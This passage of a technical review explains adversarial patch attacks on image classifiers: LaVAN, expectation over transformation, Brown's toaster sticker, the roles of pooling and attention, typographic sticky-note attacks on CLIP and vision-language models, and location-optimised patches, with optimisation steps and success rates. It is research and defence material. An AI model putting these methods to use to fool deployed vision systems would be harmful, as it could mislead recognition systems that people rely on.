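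The linear classifier from the earlier example suggests a likely reason. The procedure sets each pixel according to the weight at that position. After a shift, each weight multiplies the value chosen for a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights often differ in sign, about half the pixels now push the score the wrong way and the effects mostly cancel, as they do in random noise. Nothing in the procedure discourages such a patch, because it optimises the patch for only one position.

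This hardly matters to an attacker who edits the image file. But nobody can place a sticker precisely enough to cover the same pixels in every photograph, and the slightest movement of the camera would undo the attack.

### A random image and position at every step

To avoid optimising the patch for a single position, Karmon and colleagues picked a random image from a set of 100 and a random location in it at each step, pasted in the current patch and took one gradient step towards the target. Because the same patch carried over from step to step, later steps tended to undo changes that helped in only one place, while changes that helped almost everywhere accumulated.

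They stopped when the target had reached 90% confidence on 30 steps in a row. Requiring a run of 30 is sensible, because a single success could mean only that the image was easy, but it is not a very strict test. A patch that reached 90% confidence on nine out of ten random draws would complete such a run after a little over 200 draws on average.

Brown and colleagues had already used much the same idea, and they also varied the patch's rotation and size. LaVAN varies only the image and the patch's position, so it addresses the problem of a one-pixel shift but not that of a tilted or distant sticker.

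Karmon and colleagues computed patches, again 42 by 42 pixels, for 14 target labels in each domain. They tested the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 images that they had not used to compute them.

| | Target at 90% confidence or more | Target is the top label | Original label no longer on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Valid pixels | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

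Limiting the patch to valid pixels lowered the share of images classified as the target by about 15 points, to 74.1%. That is still high for a patch that covers 2% of an image it was not computed for. Valid-pixel patches changed the label on 78.9% of images, nearly always to the target.

The corner seems to be a difficult place for a patch. When the researchers moved the unrestricted patches across the image, testing every second pixel, the target reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, compared with 43% in the corner. Some of the other positions would have covered part of the main object, which presumably made the attack easier.

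### Easy and hard targets

Results differ widely among the 14 targets, which the averages don't show. The small selection below comes from Karmon and colleagues' table of results for the valid-pixel patches, broken down by the image's original label and the target.

| Original label | Baseball | Tree frog | Jaguar | iPod | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
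| Minivan | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Wing | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's text calls these numbers success rates, but the caption calls them the classifier's average score for the target. The caption is more likely to be right, because the test set had only 100 images spread over dozens of labels, and a success rate based on two or three images could not be 0.98.

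On either reading, baseball is an easy target and volcano is a hard one. Success also depends on the image, as the patches barely affected pictures of academic gowns, whatever the target. The researchers suggest that a baseball is recognisable from local detail, which fits in a small square, while a volcano depends on the overall shape of the scene. They offer this only as a guess, because they tried only 14 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They also computed just one valid-pixel patch per target, so a label could seem hard only because of an unlucky run.

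*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) also found that a patch's success depended strongly on the target label. When Carlini and Wagner added faint noise to handwritten digits, the hardest target required a change about three times as large, measured by L2, as the easiest.

A success rate averaged over target labels therefore depends heavily on which labels the researchers chose. An attacker who only needs the classifier to be wrong can target "baseball" and expect to beat the 74.1% average, while one who needs "volcano" will usually fail with a valid-pixel patch of this size.

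## One patch for many scenes: optimising over random transformations

Optimising a patch at random positions makes it tolerate a shift of a few pixels, but a real sticker also turns, looks smaller from a distance and moves in and out of shadow. The standard method for handling such changes is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A first version of their paper came out in 2017, and the toaster sticker built on it later that year.

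### The EOT objective

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x' that gives the target label a high probability. EOT looks for an x' that does so on average after a random change:

maximise over x': E over t ∼ T of [ log P(target | t(x')) ]

Here t is one transformation, such as "rotate by 12 degrees and darken by 0.03", and t(x') is the image the classifier receives. T is the distribution from which the attacker draws transformations, and E is the average over T. Athalye and his co-authors also wanted the change to stay faint, so they subtracted a penalty for the average visible difference between t(x') and t(x), the transformed original.

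The attacker can't compute this average exactly, because there are infinitely many rotations and shades. Instead, they draw a few transformations at random, average the gradients, take a step, and draw new transformations for the next step. Each sample's average gradient is slightly off, but the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. Reusing one fixed sample could produce a pattern that works only for those views, much as LaVAN's single-image patches worked at only one position. When each new view takes a lot of computation, the attacker can reuse some of the old ones. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and kept up to 80% of them from one step to the next.

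The attacker also has to differentiate through the transformation. Backpropagation through the classifier gives a gradient for each pixel of the transformed image, but the attacker controls the pixels of the original. If a rotation makes one transformed pixel equal to 0.75 times original pixel A plus 0.25 times original pixel B, and the gradient at the transformed pixel is +0.8, then it contributes +0.6 to the gradient at A and +0.2 to the gradient at B. Adding brightness leaves the gradient unchanged, and doubling the contrast doubles it. All these changes have the form t(x) = Rx + b, where R is a table of blending weights and b is a constant, so passing the gradient back takes one multiplication by R with its rows and columns swapped. A simple 3D renderer has the same form once the pose is fixed, since every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface pattern.

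### Results on images and printed objects

Athalye and his co-authors attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. They started with flat images, moved on to simulated 3D objects and finally printed a turtle and a baseball on a colour 3D printer.

| | Flat images | Simulated 3D objects | Printed turtle | Printed baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 images, 1,000 random views each | 200 patterns, 100 random views each | 100 photographs | 100 photographs |
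| Target label | 96.4% | 83.4% | 82% ("rifle") | 59% ("espresso") |
| Correct label | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |

The classifier labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time, so the patterns caused the errors. Many of the photographs that did not receive the target label received a related one. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster".

A million classifications strongly support the flat-image result for the transformations it covers. The physical results rest on only two objects, and the researchers chose the viewpoints by walking around them with a camera. All of these patterns are changes spread over an entire image or surface rather than patches, but the method also applies to patches because nothing in the objective depends on where the attacker may draw.

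### What a wider range costs

The attacker chooses T, and the ranges differ considerably between studies. The table includes settings from a recent study, *Vision Transformers* (2025), and from *Code from Adversarial Patch*, the notebook by Brown, Mané and colleagues that accompanies the toaster sticker.

| | Rotation | Size | Brightness and contrast | Added noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
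| Athalye and colleagues, flat images | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 times the original | ±0.05 | up to 0.1 |
| Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | any | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 units | ±0.15, and 0.5 to 2 times | up to 0.1 |
| Brown and colleagues | ±22.5° | 10% to 100% of the image's width | none | none |
| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 times the original | ±0.1, and 0.8 to 1.2 times | 0.1 |

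A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, so making every range as wide as possible is not necessarily best. Athalye and his co-authors give the example of a pattern that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees, which needs a smaller change than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling.

The linear classifier from earlier, whose weights all had a size of 0.4, shows why. Suppose that four equally likely views place one pixel of the pattern over weights of +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 and −0.4. The average weight is 0.2, so the attacker must change that pixel twice as much to get the same average gain as in a single favourable view. If the signs were unrelated from view to view, the average over 100 views would typically have a size of only about 0.04. Real views are more alike than that, particularly for broad shapes and smooth colours, which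 look similar after a small turn or shift. The effect of fine detail tends to cancel out across views.

If the transformations are extreme enough, no pattern can work. For example, if a transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, nothing the attacker drew would reach the classifier.

A patch attacker can already set pixels to any valid value, so stronger pixel changes can do little to make a patch work across a wider range of transformations. The attacker has to use a larger patch or accept a lower success rate. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* measured this trade-off on ResNet-50 with 100 target labels, testing each patch on 512 images. Patches computed for a narrow range of angles did best near those angles and poorly elsewhere. Patches computed for a wide range had a lower peak success rate but a higher average over the full circle.

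An attacker who knows that a sticker will hang upright should use a narrow range of angles, but expectation over transformation (EOT) gives no assurance that the patch will work outside that range. Brown and colleagues advise anyone who prints their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical, roughly the range they used to compute it. Their transformations also leave out views from the side, because they treat the patch as a flat picture facing the camera. Yuan and Zhang found that including realistic changes of viewing geometry in EOT widened the range of views from which a patch worked.

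### The patch version

For a patch, the attacker needs a function that pastes it into a scene. Brown and his co-authors write this as A(p, x, l, t) and call it the patch application operator. It takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, which here means a rotation and a size. It transforms the patch, moves it to l and returns the finished image. In terms of the replacement formula:

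A(p, x, l, t) = (1 − m') ⊙ x + m' ⊙ p'

Here p' is the patch after rotation, resizing and placement, and m' is the mask after the same treatment. The mask has to move with the patch, or it would cut out the wrong part of the scene. The objective is then:

maximise over p: E over x ∼ X, t ∼ T, l ∼ L of [ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

X is a set of training images and L is a distribution over locations. Averaging over X is the main addition to EOT, and it is needed because the patch has to fool the classifier whatever else is in the picture. Athalye's turtle has to be classified as a "rifle" from every side, but it is always the same turtle. The patch objective also drops EOT's penalty for visible changes.

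### One step with four images

With a batch of four images and the ranges in Brown's code, one step of the optimisation runs as follows.

1. Draw four images at random from the training set.
2. For each image, draw a rotation between −22.5 and +22.5 degrees, a width between 10% and 100% of the image, and a location where a patch of that width fits.
3. Apply A four times, so that the same patch appears in four scenes at different angles, sizes and places.
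4. Run the classifier on the four images and take the logarithm of the target's probability in each.
5. Backpropagate to the pixels of each image and then through A to the patch. Average the four gradients.
6. Move the patch's values a small step in the direction of the average, and keep them within the valid range.
7. Discard the four draws and start again with new ones.

The table follows a single value in the patch through one such step, with invented numbers.

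| Scene | Patch width | Rotation | Target's probability | Gradient for this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80% | +5° | 99% | +0.01 |
| Street | 50% | −18° | 90% | −0.05 |
| Fruit bowl | 30% | +20° | 50% | +0.40 |
| Boat | 15% | −2° | 1% | +0.20 |

The average gradient is +0.14, so a step size of 0.5 raises a value of 0.40 to 0.47. This makes the patch slightly less effective on the street scene, but it already fools the classifier there by a wide margin.

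The logarithm in the objective concentrates the optimisation on scenes where the patch is failing. As shown earlier, its push on the target's lead over a single rival is 1 minus the target's probability. For these four scenes the pushes are 0.01, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.99, so the boat accounts for about 62% of the total and the dog for less than 1%. LaVAN's difference in logits pushes equally on all four, including those where the patch already succeeds. The difference between the two objectives matters little for a patch made for one image, because the attack can stop once it has succeeded, but the logarithm seems a real advantage when one patch has to work in every scene.

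Optimising a patch takes little computation. Brown's code starts from a mid-grey disc and runs 500 steps for a patch aimed at one classifier. A patch for five classifiers took 63 minutes in the notebook's recorded run.

### The digital experiment

Brown and his co-authors tested their toaster patches on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four things to paste into an image.

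- A single-model patch, computed on one classifier and tested on the same one.
- An ensemble patch, computed on all five together, with its success averaged over the five.
- A held-out-model patch, computed on four classifiers and tested on the fifth, which is a simple black-box attack.
- A photograph of a real toaster, as a control.

For each size, the researchers pasted the item at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier labelled the image "toaster". With 400 trials, a measured rate of 90% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The code lists 18 sizes, from 1% to 50% of the image's area.

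The held-out test, at least as the code runs it, is easier than it sounds because the fifth classifier is VGG19 and the other four include VGG16, a shallower version of the same design. Later work has tested transfer between less closely related models.

The paper plots success against patch size. Karmon and colleagues read the curves as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions. On a 299 by 299 image, a round patch of that area is about 107 pixels across, compared with 42 pixels for LaVAN's square patches.

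Each curve tests the same patch at every size. During optimisation, the code draws the patch's width evenly between 10% and 100% of the image's width. A round patch that covers 10% of the image's area is only about 36% as wide as the image, so around seven in ten draws used a larger patch. Those draws may still have helped at small sizes, since *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* found that patches optimised at large sizes coped better with small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes did with large ones. The paper attributes this to large patches relying less on individual pixels and more on patterns that survive shrinking. Success still fell steeply once the patch was narrower than 30% of the image's edge. A square patch of that width covers 9% of the image, close to the 10% that Karmon's team read from Brown's curves.

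The curves describe only one target label, "toaster", and success varies widely between labels. When *Jacks of All Trades* placed patches at random, the 15 easiest of its 100 targets averaged 94.8% success, the middle 15 averaged 84.2% and the hardest 15 only 34.9%. The rate for "alp" was about 6%. "Toaster" may be neither especially easy nor especially hard, but its curves can't be assumed to hold for patches in general.

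### Why a universal patch has to be larger

A universal patch needs more pixels than a patch made for one image. The single-image patch only has to overcome one known gap between logits, and it can exploit any peculiarity of that image and position. A universal patch has to overcome the gaps in scenes the attacker has never seen, including those where the gap is very large. It also loses the fine detail that works at only one position or angle, so each pixel closes less of the gap on average. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) therefore treats image-specific patches as the stronger attack and builds its defence around them.

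The extra size a patch needs depends on which transformations it must work under. Brown's comparison with Su's one-pixel attack overstates the extra size needed to work across many scenes, because Su's attack counted any wrong label as a success and was used on tiny images.

UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, a university teaching notebook, gives a better idea of how much varying only the scene and the position reduces a patch's success. It computes a separate patch for each size and target on ResNet-34, with no rotation or resizing, and pastes each into about 5,000 images at four random positions. The figures are targeted success rates.

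| Target | 2.0% of the image | 4.6% | 8.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 79.7% | 94.5% | 98.7% |
| School bus | 78.8% | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Goldfish | 69.5% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| Toaster | 48.9% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Lipstick | 43.4% | 86.1% | 96.4% |

Here a toaster patch reaches 90% at less than half the area that Brown's needed. Most of the test images were also used to compute the patches, though according to the notebook, images left out of the computation usually gave equally good results. The classifiers also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the 10% is needed to handle rotation and, above all, to make one patch work at every size.

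For comparison, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, made a separate patch for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each patch also covered 8.2% of the image, but it was fixed in the top left corner and had a randomly chosen target. The patches produced the target on 99.98% of the images. At this size, then, a patch that has to work on any image and at any position does almost as well as one made for a single image and position. They got similar results when they kept the corner fixed but used one patch for many images. On a smaller dataset with 20 labels, those patches succeeded between 92.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the target.

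When the patch covers 2% of the image, an image-specific patch has a clearer advantage over a universal one, though mostly in confidence. In tests by Karmon and colleagues with unrestricted pixel values, universal patches made the target class the top prediction almost as often as image-specific patches did, but reached 90% confidence much less often.

### What the toaster photograph shows

Brown and colleagues found that a photograph of a real toaster was less effective than an adversarial patch of the same size at making a classifier label a scene "toaster". This suggests that the patch doesn't work merely by resembling a toaster, since the photograph resembles one more closely and covers as much of the scene.

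Their paper reports the control's results only as curves, but the notebook prints results from a few small runs. In each, the pasted item was half as wide as the image and covered about 20% of its area. With the toaster photograph pasted in, Inception v3 classified 1 of 16 images as "toaster". A patch computed on Xception fooled Xception on 15 of 16, and a patch computed on four other models fooled VGG19 on 14 of 16. Each run tested a different classifier, and the patches were computed and tested on only a handful of stand-in images. Even so, the gap between 1 and 14 is too wide to be explained by chance.

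The optimisation evidently finds something that raises the toaster logit far more than a toaster does, but a patch can still resemble its target. Karmon and colleagues note that Brown's patches do so to some extent, and the smallest goldfish patch in the UvA DL Notebooks examples clearly shows a goldfish.

The control is limited because the team used only one toaster photograph, whereas the patch was optimised over hundreds of steps. A search through thousands of toaster photographs might have found a more effective one. The comparison is also less informative at the largest sizes, because "toaster" is a reasonable label when a toaster fills half the picture.

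## Why a small region can decide the whole image

A universal patch covers a few per cent of a picture but has to outweigh everything else in it. To explain why this is possible, researchers have looked at the task classifiers learn, how networks combine information from different parts of the image, and which visual features they respond to.

### Is the patch simply the most salient thing in the picture?

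Brown and colleagues trace the weakness to ImageNet's rule of one correct label per photograph, under which a network learns to pick out the most "salient" item. They believe a patch determines the label because it is much more salient than any real object. The toaster photograph's poor results fit this explanation, but they would also fit almost any other.

If "salient" only means that the patch adds more to the winning logit than anything else does, the claim that a patch works because it is salient nearly restates that the attack works. Testing the claim requires a measure of salience that doesn't depend on the outcome. Karmon and colleagues took an image that a patch had pushed into the wrong class and changed the whole image, inside and outside the patch, in small gradient steps until Inception v3 returned to the original label. They then added up the size of the changes at each pixel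 to map where the image had changed. They also made maps using steps that lowered the target label's score instead of raising the original label's.

In a picture of a killer whale that the classifier labeled a baseball, many of the repair's changes were inside the patch, but many others strengthened features of the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car that it labeled an iPod with 98% confidence, the repair changed the front of the car and left the patch almost untouched.

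The team then made such maps for 2,800 images, each with a universal patch in the bottom right corner. In each map they found the 42 by 42 window with the most change. The table shows how often that window overlapped the patch.

| Patch values and direction of repair | Window with the largest single change | Window with the largest total change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, towards the original label | 0.4% | 0.15% |
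| Unrestricted, away from the target | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixels, towards the original label | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixels, away from the target | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. The valid-pixel patches stood out about twice as often as chance when measured by total change, but the patches stood out less often than chance by the other measures. Karmon and colleagues conclude that the patch is not particularly salient to the network.

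### What a gradient says about cause

The patch caused these errors, since the classifier gave the original label without it. A gradient instead measures how the logits would respond to a further small change in the patched image.

The earlier linear classifier with 100 pixels shows the difference. Its gradient is its list of weights, which is the same with or without the patch. The nine patch pixels caused the whole error, but because all the weights had the same size, a gradient repair would put only 9% of its changes there. Saturation adds a further complication in deep networks. Once a pattern has driven part of the network close to its limit, small changes to the pattern have little effect, although removing it would have a large one.

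The experiment counts against the claim that a classifier is most sensitive to small changes at the patch, and it suggests that a defender can't reliably find a patch by looking for the largest gradients. It doesn't show that the patch contributes little to the classifier's answer.

The result also depends on the architecture. Gu and colleagues measured gradients for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover 0.51% of the image. On ResNet-50, the patch accounted for 0.42% of the total gradient for the correct label, slightly less than its share of the area. On the vision transformer DeiT-small, it accounted for 1.98%. The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% on ResNet-50.

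### A decal that suppressed evidence

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested decals on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images, using segmentation models, which label every pixel separately. The decals worked by suppressing the evidence for "vehicle". Grad-CAM, a method that produces a rough map of the image evidence a network uses for a class, showed that this evidence faded beneath the decal and didn't reappear elsewhere. Only 0% to 6% of what remained lay inside the decal's outline, whereas the evidence should have moved there if the decal had worked by attracting it.

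This is weak evidence against Brown's explanation of patches on classifiers. The decal only had to make pixels lose the label "vehicle", and a map of vehicle evidence can't show whether the decal created evidence for something else. The objects in a segmentation model's image also don't compete for a single label. Shrestha and colleagues couldn't get usable maps from object detectors and draw no conclusion about them. A decal's effect beyond its outline depended heavily on how many scenes it had to work in. With unrestricted colours, decals computed for a single frame removed 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside their outline, while a universal decal removed 6.5%.

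### Receptive fields and averaging

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 computes its features with small filters. The part of the image that can affect a feature is called its receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer combines nine neighbouring pixels. A second layer of such filters combines nine neighbouring results from the first, so each of its features has a 5 by 5 receptive field, and a third layer extends this to 7 by 7. Layers that skip every other position make receptive fields grow faster in later layers.

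By its last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 has reduced a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with a receptive field that covers all or nearly all of the image. A patch can therefore affect positions far from it, though it usually affects nearby ones most. The network averages each feature over the 49 positions and computes the logits from these averages. Since both steps are linear, this gives the same result as computing logits at each position and then averaging them.

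Suppose "banana" leads "toaster" by 2 at each of 49 positions, and a patch then changes four of them. The other 45 still contribute 90 in favour of "banana", so "toaster" wins only if its lead at the four averages more than 22.5. If it leads by 30 at each, the average lead for "banana" is (90 − 120) / 49 = −0.61, and "toaster" wins. Under a majority vote, "banana" would have won by 45 to 4. It would also have won if the lead at any one position were limited to 5, with an average of (90 − 20) / 49 = +1.43. Plain averaging has no such limit, so a few extreme values can outweigh many ordinary ones.

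The more positions a patch reaches, the less extreme its values need to be. With 12 positions, "toaster" would need a lead of just over 6.2 at each, and with 25, just over 1.9. A network with small receptive fields limits how many positions the patch can reach. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence that uses such a network, so that the attacker has to produce abnormally high values in a small region, where the defence can look for them.

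Gu and colleagues found indirect support for the role of receptive fields. Their patches fooled ResNet-18 most often when placed near the centre of the image, but fooled a small transformer, DeiT-tiny, about equally often everywhere. ImageNet photographs usually have their main object in the middle, so they repeated the ResNet test on photographs with the object in a corner. The centre was still the most vulnerable place. They suggest that pixels there affect more of the network's features than pixels in the corners do. This may partly explain why the universal patches of Karmon and colleagues did worse in the corner than elsewhere.

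### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer such as DeiT-small cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An additional class token gathers the information used to choose the final label. The tokens exchange information through attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. To update a token, the model multiplies its query by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel.

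If all 197 attention scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises its own token's score by 8, that token's weight rises to 2,981 / (2,981 + 196), or about 94%. Attention therefore allows an attacker to increase the patch's share of the result, whereas average pooling fixes each position's share, so the attacker has to make the values there extreme.

One token can draw the attention of nearly all the others. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that the queries in trained transformers tend to form one cluster and the keys another. If the patch moves its key towards the cluster of queries, it becomes the best match for most of them. The team tested 16 by 16 pixel patches in the top left corner of 1,000 images, counting any wrong label as a success for the attacker. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0%. The transformer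 ViT-B fell from 85.0% to 3.1% under an ordinary attack, and to 0.1% when the attack also raised the class token's attention score for the patch. The team also attacked DETR, an object detector that uses attention, by optimizing the patch only to change attention in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output as an objective. In the worst affected of four versions, mean average precision fell from 54.4% to 2.1%.

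Attention also provides a clear case of saturation. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. The reason follows from a formula in Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*:

rate of change of a head's output with a token's score = A × (V − F)

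A is the token's weight, V is its value and F is the head's current output, with V and F measured along one chosen direction. For the token with a weight of 94%, F is close to V, so the rate is only about 0.06 times the gap between the token's value and the average of the others. Removing the token would change the output by 0.94 times that gap. A region with a small gradient can therefore still have a large total effect, though this doesn't explain the maps from Karmon and colleagues, who tested a convolutional network.

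Gu and colleagues compared optimised patches with ordinary image damage, such as noise or blur. When they damaged 160 of an image's 196 squares, DeiT-small misclassified 22.1% of the images it had previously got right, and ResNet-50 misclassified 43.4%. DeiT-small, a transformer, gave the damaged squares little weight. But a single optimised square attracted its attention and fooled it about twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50.

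The team also tested whether attention caused the errors, which maps of attention alone can't prove. They divided all scores by a number greater than 1 before the softmax, which makes the weights more even. In the example above, dividing by 2 would cut the patch's weight from 94% to about 22%. This change made the transformers harder to fool and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images. The patch fooled Mixer, which cuts the image into squares but has no attention, on 31.4% of images, close to the 30.6% for ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer whose tokens attend only to others nearby, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. These results are good evidence that attention across the whole image makes these transformers more vulnerable to the patch. Brown's idea that the patch captures the network's attention is therefore close to literally true for them.

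*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) overstates the difference between transformers and convolutional networks when it says that earlier patches for transformers, unlike those for convolutional networks, had to line up exactly with the squares. Moving a finished image-specific patch by one pixel ruins it on both kinds of network, and patches that Gu and colleagues computed at random positions still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for aligned ones.

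### Why two studies of transformers disagree

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable to a patch whose values could change without limit. Their attack selects the square that other tokens attend to most, and can also optimize the patch to draw more attention to that square. They then limited how far each value could change. The table gives the accuracy after an attack on one square.

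| Largest change per value | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| 32/255 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| No limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer was more robust to weak changes but less robust to strong ones. The ranking also reversed as the number of altered pixels grew. When the attack could change only about 25 pixels in the square, DeiT-small kept 69.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. With about 200 pixels, DeiT-small kept 16.6% and ResNet-50 kept 26.5%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on how strong and how concentrated the change is.

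Gu and colleagues found no such reversal. At the same limit of 8/255, their patches fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%.

The two studies' results most likely differ because of how the models were trained. Fu and colleagues downloaded official models that had been trained in different ways. Gu and colleagues trained each transformer and its convolutional counterpart with the same procedure, because they had found that training details alone could change the results. In a test on small images, a patch fooled one version of ResNet-18 51.3% of the time. Adding only group normalization raised this to 71.1% and barely changed accuracy on clean images.

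The two ResNet-50s also behaved very differently. A single unlimited patch cut the official version's accuracy to 31.6% even when Fu's team chose the square at random, while Gu's patches fooled their own version on only 30.6% of the images it had classified correctly. Gu's attack should have been stronger, because it ran for up to 10,000 steps and Fu's ran for 250. The matched training used by Gu and colleagues is better for comparing architectures, but Fu's results are more useful to someone deciding which of these downloaded models to deploy.

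### Features of the target in miniature

Averaging and attention explain how a few positions can outweigh the rest, but not which pattern the attacker should put there. Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their universal patches contained fur, eyes, beaks or the overall shape of the target, and to some extent looked like miniature versions of it. The optimisation may be finding the features that the classifier learned from real objects and putting them in a small square, in a stronger form than any photograph would show. This would fit with "baseball" being easy to target, since it has a distinctive local texture. The explanation works less well for patches made for one image, since a tiny jaguar would still look like a jaguar after moving by one pixel.

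Handwritten labels are a purer case because the attacker doesn't optimise anything. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with text and classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reports units in CLIP that respond to an idea in many different forms. One responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", and dollar signs over a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reports that CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when the apple carried a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI calls these typographic attacks and compares them to adversarial patches, except that they need only pen and paper. They depend on the model having learned to recognise written words, so they can't explain the toaster sticker's effect on an ImageNet classifier. But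 they do show that a small region can decide the answer by triggering a feature that the model normally uses correctly.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on newer models. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated word written on them, and had each model choose between the object and the word. For comparison, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour. The table shows how often some of the models chose the object.

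| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The note stayed in place in both conditions, so the writing caused the difference. Guessing would give 50%, which means CLIP chose the written word more often than the correct label. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points. The two LLaVA models process images with the same version of CLIP, which scored only 33.9% by itself, so a larger language model can apparently correct much of the error. Training data also matters, as the feature explanation would predict. With the word visible, the ViT-B/16 architecture scored between 68.4% and 91.8%, depending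 on the training dataset.

The meaning of misleading text matters far more than its appearance. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edited the misleading text in 600 images and asked two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, questions about them. The unedited text had cut the models' average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or otherwise changing the text's appearance raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. The second average includes edits that delete the text, which would be expected to work, but also edits that replace the word with a vaguer one, such as "object" for "pen".

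Liu and colleagues traced the effect of a misleading written word on CLIP's vision transformers to particular attention heads that respond mainly to writing. In those heads, they stopped the class token from taking in information from the rest of the image. This made the models substantially better at naming the object despite the word, with no further training.

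## Where the patch goes and how it looks

Most attacks described so far put the patch in a corner or at a random spot and use whatever pattern the optimisation produces. An attacker can also search for a good position, which makes the attack stronger, or constrain the pattern to look harmless, which usually weakens the attack.

### Moving the patch while computing it

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, by Rao, Stutz and Schiele, describes an untargeted, image-specific attack that alternates between adjusting the patch's pixels and its position. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and the patch is 8 by 8, or 6.25% of the image area. The patch may not cover any of the central 10 by 10 pixels, so that it can't simply hide the object.

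1. Compute the loss, here minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. It rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer.
2. Change every patch value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the valid range.
3. Try the new patch two pixels up, down, left and right of its current position, and compute the loss for each.
4. If the highest of the four losses exceeds the loss from step 1, move the patch there. Otherwise leave it in place.

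If the loss in step 1 was 1.2 and the four trial positions give 1.0, 1.5, 1.3 and 0.8, the patch moves down, to the position that gave 1.5. The comparison is slightly flawed because it uses the loss from before the pixels changed. With the new pixels, the old position might have given 1.6. This probably does little harm, since the attack can return the best patch from any step.

With the four trials, the classifier has to run five times per step instead of once. A version that needs fewer runs tries a single random direction. Both searches are local and probably settle on a position early, because a patch fitted to one position usually fails when it moves by even a pixel. The team therefore restarted each attack 33 times and counted the classifier as fooled on an image if any attempt worked.

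The tests used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with ten labels, and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German road signs with 43 labels. The table gives the share of images the network got wrong.

| Position of the patch | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Fixed, near the top left corner | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| Random | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Random start, then one direction tried per step | 100.0% | 98.3% |
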